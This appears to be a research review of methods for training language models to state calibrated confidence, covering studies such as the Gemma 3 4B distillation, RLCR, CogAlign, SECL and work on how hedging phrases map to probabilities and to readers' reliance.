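In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026), Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in a single reply the confidence that would otherwise take ten sampled answers to estimate. Before collecting the data, he publicly registered his plan, including the results that would make him stop. Gemma answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained Gemma on its most common answer followed by that percentage.

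The plan was to keep only questions on which Gemma's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers. This filter removed almost all the examples that would have taught it to express doubt. Gemma had answered 963 questions correctly all ten times, 729 incorrectly all ten times, and 308 correctly only some of the time. The filter left 1,107 questions, of which 963 (87%) had a target confidence of 95%. A model can do well on such data by writing "95%" for every question, and Gemma learned to do this. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which met the plan's condition for stopping.

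Cacioli then removed the filter and repeated the training on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new TriviaQA questions rose to 0.774. Because he made this change after seeing the failure, the result is exploratory and needs an independent repeat.

Gemma learned something useful only when its training percentages were paired with the right questions. Cacioli trained a second copy on the same answers and percentages, but shuffled the percentages among the questions. Both copies fitted their training data equally well, yet on new questions the second copy's AUROC was 0.501, which is chance. This helps to rule out the possibility that Gemma had learned only to write "5%" about half the time, whatever the question.

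The model learned only a crude measure of confidence, stating either 5% or 95% in nearly every reply. Those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time respectively, for an ECE of about 0.18. The stated confidences therefore help separate right answers from wrong ones, but they are too extreme to take literally. Accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The false answers in the training data probably aren't the main reason, because accuracy fell just as much with the filter in place.

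The title is also misleading about the target, which depends on how many sampled answers are correct, not on how many agree. Ten identical wrong answers got a target of 5%, although they were perfectly consistent. If Norwich were the right city in the running example, Gemma would have learned to say "Bournemouth, 35%", because three of its answers would have been correct, even though its consistency was 50%. The study reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, but that signal is computed by checking answers against the answer key. Agreement alone would do worse. The experiment shows that training can put a signal about correctness into words, but it provides little evidence about faithful calibration.

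### Rewards that favour the true probability

A factual target doesn't require ten samples per question. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and then gave it the reward

R = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

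Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is never negative, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right (q = p). That maximum is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If "Bournemouth" has a 50% chance of being correct, stating 50% gives an average reward of 0.25, stating 90% gives 0.09, and stating 100% gives 0.

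The correctness term is needed because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Some other scores, such as the logarithmic score, fail even with this term. The logarithmic score also favours honest probabilities, but its penalties have no limit. An honest "Bournemouth, 50%" would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for scores with bounded penalties.

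They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. These are the results on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
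| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The trained model's calibration is excellent on familiar questions, and it loses almost no accuracy on them. Its average gap on the other sets is 0.21, which is still large but about half that of the untrained model.

On HotpotQA, RLCR's reward improved calibration more than its instruction to analyze uncertainty did. When a model trained only for correctness was given RLCR's prompt, which includes that instruction, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without any such analysis.

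Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. The total, which should be at most 1, was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other questions. A model trained this way may still assign high confidence to two conflicting answers, such as Bournemouth and Norwich.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the same reward, written as 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Training with it reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 on factual reasoning questions, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that were errors of knowledge stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

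That paper also trained a model to write a special marker in its reasoning when it becomes uncertain. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns 0 with the marker and −2 without. Leaving the marker out pays only if

5p − 2(1 − p) > 3.5p, or p > 0.57.

With this reward, the model learns a threshold instead of a probability. After training, 59% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%. Accuracy across six question sets rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of replies that ended with a proper answer line also rose, from 59% to almost 100%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from finishing the answer in the required form.

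### Mixing consistency with correctness

Two questions can have the same share of correct samples for different reasons. If none of ten answers is right, the model may have repeated one mistake or guessed ten different cities. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that the model is more confident in the first situation and that its target should reflect this. Their target, CogConf, adjusts the share of correct samples s by the spread of the others. If H is the entropy of the answers that aren't correct, divided by ln 10 for ten samples, and a is the share of refusals, then

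CogConf = s + 0.25(1 − s)H if at least one sample is correct, and 0.25(1 − a)(1 − H) if none is.

In the second case, H covers only the wrong answers, leaving out refusals. For the running example, with different cities assumed to be correct, the targets would be:

| Ten sampled answers | Correct city | Intrinsic confidence in Bournemouth | Share correct | CogConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Bournemouth | Norwich | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
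| 5 Bournemouth, 3 Norwich, 2 Swindon | Derby | 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 Bournemouth, 3 Norwich, 2 Swindon | Norwich | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 5 Bournemouth, 3 Norwich, 2 Swindon | Bournemouth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

CogConf is a factual target that stays close to the share of correct answers, with a small allowance for consistency. The paper presents it as a measure of the model's internal belief, but a model that always names the same wrong city should learn to state 25%, even though its intrinsic confidence is 100%.

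The training method, CogAlign, rewards Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for stating a confidence close to CogConf and adds a bonus for correct answers. Average ECE over six question sets fell from 25.4% to 6.4%, and AUROC rose from 56.5% to 67.3%. To check whether the adjustment helps, Li and colleagues also trained the models with the share of correct samples alone. On the four question sets outside the training data, CogConf gave a lower ECE in seven of eight comparisons, but the advantage exceeded five percentage points only on SportQA, a set of sports questions. Training with the share of correct samples therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models.

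### Learning from the model's own checks

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes SECL, a method for training a model's confidence without an answer key. It uses a signal from Kadavath and colleagues, the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Models tend to agree with any answer they are shown, so SECL also measures this probability for four alternative answers or, in multiple-choice questions, for the other options. The confidence target is high only if the model rates its own answer as more likely to be correct than the alternatives.

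The model keeps learning while it answers questions. When the entropy of its output suggests that a new kind of question has arrived, it trains on the next 50 questions, skipping those where its stated confidence already roughly agrees with the check. To limit the damage when the check is wrong, each update aims to close only half the difference between the two, and treats any difference above 15 percentage points as 15. If the model states 90% and the check gives 30%, the new target is 82.5%.

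Hedna and colleagues tested four models on a stream of 2,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

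ECE fell by 56% to 78%, but AUROC also fell in three of the four models. Those three had learned roughly how confident to be on average but had become slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The check had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.72, so it provided information about which answers were right that the models did not learn from the training. The reduction in ECE also depended on the order of the questions, and was between 16% and 60% when the order was reversed.

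When Hedna and colleagues replaced the check with agreement among ten samples as the training target, the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B rose to 0.432, more than twice its value before training. They treat this as a failure of the signal, which is fair if the aim is factual calibration. But the model may have become more faithful, which they didn't measure.

### Data needs and the risk of a learned style

The methods differ in what a developer has to supply:

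| Method | Target | Training questions | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Agreement among samples | 5,654, ten samples each | No |
| RLMF | Agreement, plus correctness | 2,000 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B study | Share of samples correct | 2,000, ten samples each | Yes |
| RLCR | Correctness | 20,000 on HotpotQA | Yes |
| CogAlign | Share correct, adjusted for spread | TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, ten samples each | Yes |
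| SECL | The model's check of its answer | 6% to 26% of a 2,000-question stream | No |

This training takes little computing time by a developer's standards. Eikema and colleagues needed 15 hours to generate their data and about two and a half to train each model on a single graphics processor. Getting an answer key is a bigger obstacle, because many of the questions people ask an assistant have no agreed answer. Faithful targets don't require one, at least for claims short enough that a program can tell whether two samples agree.

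Like a probe, a trained model may rely on the type of question rather than on an estimate of its own uncertainty. For instance, it could call every answer about a little-known film "unlikely". Testing it on other kinds of question can expose this. Gemma's AUROC fell from 0.774 on TriviaQA to 0.616 on MMLU, and RLCR's calibration also weakened on other datasets. RLMF generalized best, though it also had the most varied set of rewards.

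The shuffled targets in the Gemma study rule out hedging that ignores the question, but not hedging by topic, because shuffling also breaks the link between topic and confidence. Comparing different answers to the same question is more informative because the topic stays the same. When Eikema and colleagues sampled OLMo-2-13B on who directed the film *Anything Else*, it called Woody Allen "very likely" and a name that came up only once "almost impossible". The hedge must therefore depend on something more specific than topic. The hedges weren't very precise, however, since other samples called Woody Allen "certain" or "quite likely".

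A stronger test would change what the model knows after it has been trained to express uncertainty. Researchers could teach it the answers to some of the questions it used to hedge on, without showing it any hedged replies. A model that had learned to report its own uncertainty should stop hedging on those questions, while one that hedges by topic would still call a city "unlikely" even though it now gives that city as its answer every time.

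## Can readers and software rely on the words?

A hedge is useful only if the person or program receiving the answer can tell how much doubt it expresses. "Likely" should convey roughly the same confidence in "likely Bournemouth", an answer about cities, as in "likely quinine", an answer about chemistry. If the model can act, such as by searching the web, its actions should fit the doubt it expresses.

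### Does a hedge keep its meaning?

In May 2026, Liu and Cohan estimated what hedges mean in the answers of 13 models on 11 question sets. The models include GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results are more current than most on this subject. A system prompt asked each model to hedge its answers, with at most one hedge per sentence. As before, the value of a phrase is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it, which they measured with 20 further responses. Liu and Cohan calculated this value separately for each question set, ignored phrases that a model used fewer than ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase.

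These are some of the values for Qwen3-32B:

| Phrase | PopQA | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

People in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey typically read "likely" as 0.70. When Qwen writes "likely", its average confidence is close to that on PopQA but near 1 on SciQ. Qwen therefore doesn't use "likely" only when its confidence is between 0.6 and 0.8, because its average would then fall in that range on every question set.

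The order of the phrases varies less across datasets than the confidence each one indicates. "Probably" indicated higher confidence than "possibly" on all 11 datasets. But "possibly" on SciQ indicated higher confidence than "probably" on PopQA, so someone who compares hedges across subjects could trust the wrong answer.

To test whether a program could decode the hedges, Liu and Cohan used the values from one set of questions to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. They also calculated how well the ranking of the phrases on one question set correlated with the ranking on another:

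| Model | Average error, same set | Average error, different set | Rank correlation, all phrases | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

GPT-5's error more than doubles on a different question set. An error of 0.26 is larger than the difference between the probabilities people assign to "likely" and "about even".

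Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much steadier, partly because the values of its phrases hardly differ. On a typical question set, their standard deviation is only 8% of the mean. If every phrase went with a confidence of about 0.9, a program could predict the confidence accurately without reading the phrase.

Qwen is one of several models whose rankings look consistent mainly because they include unhedged sentences. Without them, the correlation fell in 11 of the 13 models, and the median dropped from 0.77 to 0.39. This may overstate the problem, because a rank correlation also falls when near-synonyms swap places. Qwen's values for "probably" and "likely" never differ by more than 0.05, so readers learn nothing from a change in their order.

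An unhedged sentence isn't a reliable sign of confidence either. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for "most likely" and 0.89 for "often". "Often" may not belong in this comparison, though, because it doesn't always express doubt about a claim. When GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae, the word described how often this is true of the oceans.

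### Fitting a value to each phrase

A program could also learn what a hedge means from how often the hedged answers are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, presented a method for this, called VOCAL, at the machine learning conference ICML. VOCAL gives each phrase a value between 0 and 1 and averages the values of all the phrases in an answer. If c is that average and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it chooses the values that minimise the average of

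−z ln c − (1 − z) ln(1 − c).

If every answer contained exactly one hedge, the best value for "likely" would be the share of right answers among those that used it.

Many phrases are rare, so VOCAL also pulls the values of similar phrases together. It measures similarity by the overlap between their three-unit strings, presumably of letters. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six different three-letter strings, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The adjustment is small, but it could pull the values of opposites together, and it matters most for the rare phrases it is meant to help.

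Duan and colleagues compared the fitted values with human readings of 115 phrases, which they compiled from published studies. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on SciQ:

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "reasonable to assume" | 0.605 | 0.355 |

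Taken at face value, the results show that GPT-4o was always wrong when it wrote "likely" and more reliable when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely". One possible reason is that a model that usually writes "certain" uses "very likely" only when its uncertainty is high.

But the GPT-4o column may not contain probabilities. Every GPT-4o value in the comparison is a multiple of 1/31, rounded to three decimal places. The fitting described above wouldn't normally produce this pattern, but ranking the phrases and rescaling the ranks from 0 to 1 could. In that case, 0.000 would mean only that "likely" ranked last, which could also happen by chance to a phrase that GPT-4o seldom used.

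The human column has a problem too. Duan and colleagues converted some of its values from a seven-point confidence scale to a scale from 0 to 1. This probably explains why "absolutely certain" is no higher than "almost certain", and why "don't know" has a value of 0.43.

The fitted values are more convincing as a way to predict errors. With human values, GPT-4o's hedges on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.41, so the model tended to sound surer when it was wrong. With fitted values, the AUROC rose to about 0.6, and it was between 0.57 and 0.72 in six other combinations of model and question set. These scores are modest, but VOCAL needs only one answer per question once it has learned the values from 300 questions with known answers in each set. Values learned from one model also worked fairly well on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ.

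These hedges may differ from those that models write without being instructed to hedge. The prompt listed phrases from the human table, with an instruction to include some of them naturally in the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, correctly recommended looking into bright light to trigger a sneeze, but its answer began with "I'm not completely confident, but I think". Under an ordinary prompt, all five of its sampled answers agreed, so the instruction may have caused the hedge. On a medical question, the same model used the phrase "fairly confident" for a wrong diagnosis, although its sampled answers named different causes.

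### What readers do with hedges

People read the same hedge differently. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, the middle half of respondents put "likely" between 0.65 and 0.75, "we believe" between 0.65 and 0.85 and "unlikely" between 0.10 and 0.30. Only "about even" meant nearly the same to everyone. Even a model that always used each phrase for the same probability would therefore leave some readers too trusting and others too doubtful.

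*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways readers can misjudge a model. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model tell right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine's 2025 announcement of the published version reported that people generally overestimate how accurate models are, and that changing the models' explanations can help people gauge the uncertainty.

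Closing the average calibration gap doesn't necessarily help readers tell which answers are doubtful. Suppose a model is 0.9 confident in half its answers and 0.5 confident in the other half, and a reader trusts all of them at 0.9. The model's average confidence is 0.7, so the average calibration gap is 0.2. If the model adds the same mild hedge to every answer and the reader's trust drops to 0.7, the average gap disappears, but the reader still trusts the doubtful answers as much as the others.

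Reading a phrase as a probability is also different from acting on it. In Duan and colleagues' table, people read "I'm not sure, but it may be" as a probability of 0.53. In the 2024 study *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on only 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The comparison is rough because the wording and methods differ, but it suggests that people can think an answer is about as likely as not to be right and still not rely on it. Faithfulness scores use people's probability readings, so they don't measure how much a hedge changes what people do. According to Duan and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues found that the phrasing of uncertainty affects users' reliance and trust.

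### Do models act on their confidence?

An assistant that can search or spend money also makes its own decisions. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those decisions match the model's confidence in seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. Depending on the experiment, confidence was measured from token probabilities, from sampled answers or by asking the model for a number. None of the experiments used hedges.

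The first experiment was a betting game. If the market gives an event a probability m and the model gives it p, a dollar bet on the event has an expected profit of p/m − 1 dollars. A model that wants to maximise its expected money should bet everything on the event if p is greater than m. With logarithmic utility, which penalises large losses more heavily, it should bet the share

(p − m)/(1 − m).

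For a fair coin with a market probability of 0.25 for heads, a model with $100 should therefore bet $100 in the first case and about $33 in the second. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did this perfectly, and every model except Gemma always chose the correct side of the bet.

The models did much worse on real forecasting questions from the website Metaculus, where they had to use their own estimates. Pal and colleagues first asked each model for its belief, then showed it the market probability and told it to bet in line with its belief. Each model chose the side that matched its belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often made most of their bets against their beliefs. With logarithmic utility, most models would have come closer to the best bet by not betting.

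Some of these mismatches may be reasonable. A model that sees the market probability may adopt it as a better estimate than its own. Neither side is then a good bet, so the choice could go either way. But this can't easily explain why a model would bet against its belief more than half the time. The models also chose mostly the same sides with both kinds of utility, so their bets weren't simply random.

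In the second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool if they were unsure. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct. Models generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate, and it was close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities.

In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should be more likely to back down when it is less sure of its answer, and most models showed this pattern to some extent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

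Pal and colleagues conclude that good calibration doesn't predict consistent action. Across the seven models, calibration and consistency had an average correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.51 for task performance and consistency. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so little can be concluded about either relationship from these figures.

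They also report that sampled answers predicted behaviour best, with a consistency of 0.61, against 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated confidence. This comparison isn't direct, because they used sampling only in the experiment where a user challenged the answer, and only for the three open models. They asked for stated confidence only in the other two experiments.

In the user challenges, telling the open models to add a confidence percentage to their first answer raised consistency with sampled confidence by 0.19. The written number may have given the models something to refer to when the user objected. But an instruction to answer briefly also raised consistency, by 0.10, so some of the gain may be unrelated to confidence.

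Kumaran's experiments were more favourable, since reported confidence predicted fairly well whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain. Making that choice resembles reporting confidence more than betting or searching does. A developer who wants an agent to search when it is unsure should therefore test how it uses the search tool, because neither its hedges nor its calibration guarantees that it will do so.

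### Is faithful wording a reachable goal?

Yona, Geva and Matias argued in May 2026 that developers can make a model's wording faithful to its confidence even if they can't eliminate its errors. To avoid every error, the model would have to distinguish its true answers from its false ones, and the network may lack the information to do so. Faithful wording only requires the model to detect its own confidence and choose a matching phrase. For example, if its confidence in the answer "Bournemouth" is 0.6, the phrase should convey that level of confidence, whether or not 60% of such answers are true.

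They add that a model that hedges faithfully can give all its right answers, with a warning on the doubtful ones, while a model that refuses when unsure has to withhold many of them. In their simulation, a model using a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.85, at the top of the range they found for factual questions, would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. That share falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95.

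Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that a network represents the truth of every obscure fact, so even better probes might not find all the missing information. The evidence so far supports them on factual questions. On competition mathematics, though, one of Sarfati and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.93. The drawbacks of refusing to answer may therefore become acceptable in some fields much earlier than in others.

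Faithful wording seems feasible in principle, but the claim makes it sound easier than it is. Although a developer can compute a model's confidence by running it many times, the model doesn't necessarily have that result when it writes its answer, especially if each answer needs a long chain of reasoning.

Yona, Geva and Matias point out another difficulty, which they call the bootstrapping paradox. Base models rarely express doubt, so developers have to show them examples of hedged answers. But the right hedge depends on the model's current knowledge. If an example answers a question about a city with "I'm not sure" and the model has since learned the answer, the example teaches the model to express doubt it doesn't have.

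### Consistent errors

Faithful wording doesn't flag an error that a model makes every time. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 70 of them the same way every time, and 60 of those answers are right. Its answers to the other 30 vary between attempts, and the reader gets a right answer to ten of them. Without hedges, the model states all 30 of its errors as facts. Perfectly faithful wording would add a hedge to 20 of them, but the model would still state the ten consistent errors as facts.

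The unhedged answers are now 86% right, up from 70%, which gives readers a reason to check them less. Someone who used to look up every fifth answer would have caught about two of the ten consistent errors. If the same person now checks only the hedged answers, they will miss all ten.

If the model has learned a false answer, it also gives that answer to everyone who asks, so people who compare answers will become more certain of it. If it were guessing at random, a thousand people asking about the same city would get different wrong answers, and some of them might notice.

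The problem also affects search. Yona, Geva and Matias describe faithful uncertainty as a control layer for agents, which would avoid unnecessary searches by searching only when their confidence is low, and would weigh what they find against the answer they would otherwise give. But an agent that consistently gives the same wrong answer has high confidence, so it wouldn't search. If it did, it might give the correct page too little weight. When a mistake would have serious consequences, a program should look up the answer even if the model's confidence is high.

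Yona, Geva and Matias present faithful wording as an addition to giving models more knowledge, not a replacement for it. How much of the problem faithful wording leaves unsolved depends on the share of errors that are consistent, meaning that the model repeats the same wrong answer. Cacioli's count of the questions that Gemma 3 4B got wrong all ten times doesn't give that share, because it doesn't distinguish the same mistake made ten times from ten different guesses.

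### The cost of hedging right answers

A faithful model also has to hedge many answers that are right. If it has a confidence of 0.6 in each of 100 answers and that confidence is well calibrated, 60 of the answers it hedges are correct. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that their value survives, because the reader still receives them. That depends on whether the reader uses them. The reliance figures from 2024 give a rough idea of how many of these answers people would use, if their reliance depended only on the opening phrase:

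| Opening phrase | Right answers used | Wrong answers used |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 2 | 2 |
| "I believe it's" | 38 | 26 |
| "I am certain it's" | 58 | 38 |

For a reader who has no time to check, the strong hedge works almost like a refusal, because the reader discards nearly all the right answers. If checking is easy, the hedged answer still helps by giving the reader a name to look up. With "I believe it's", the reader keeps most of the right answers but also most of the errors. When every answer in a group has the same confidence, the phrasing can change how many answers the reader uses, but it can't help the reader pick out the right ones.

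Users may also prefer confident answers. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that they aren't asking for hedges in creative work, where invention is welcome, but a person asking a factual question may still choose the assistant that sounds surer. Their stronger reply is that in a long answer, a model can flag a single date or line of code and state the rest plainly, so that most of what it gets right carries no hedge.
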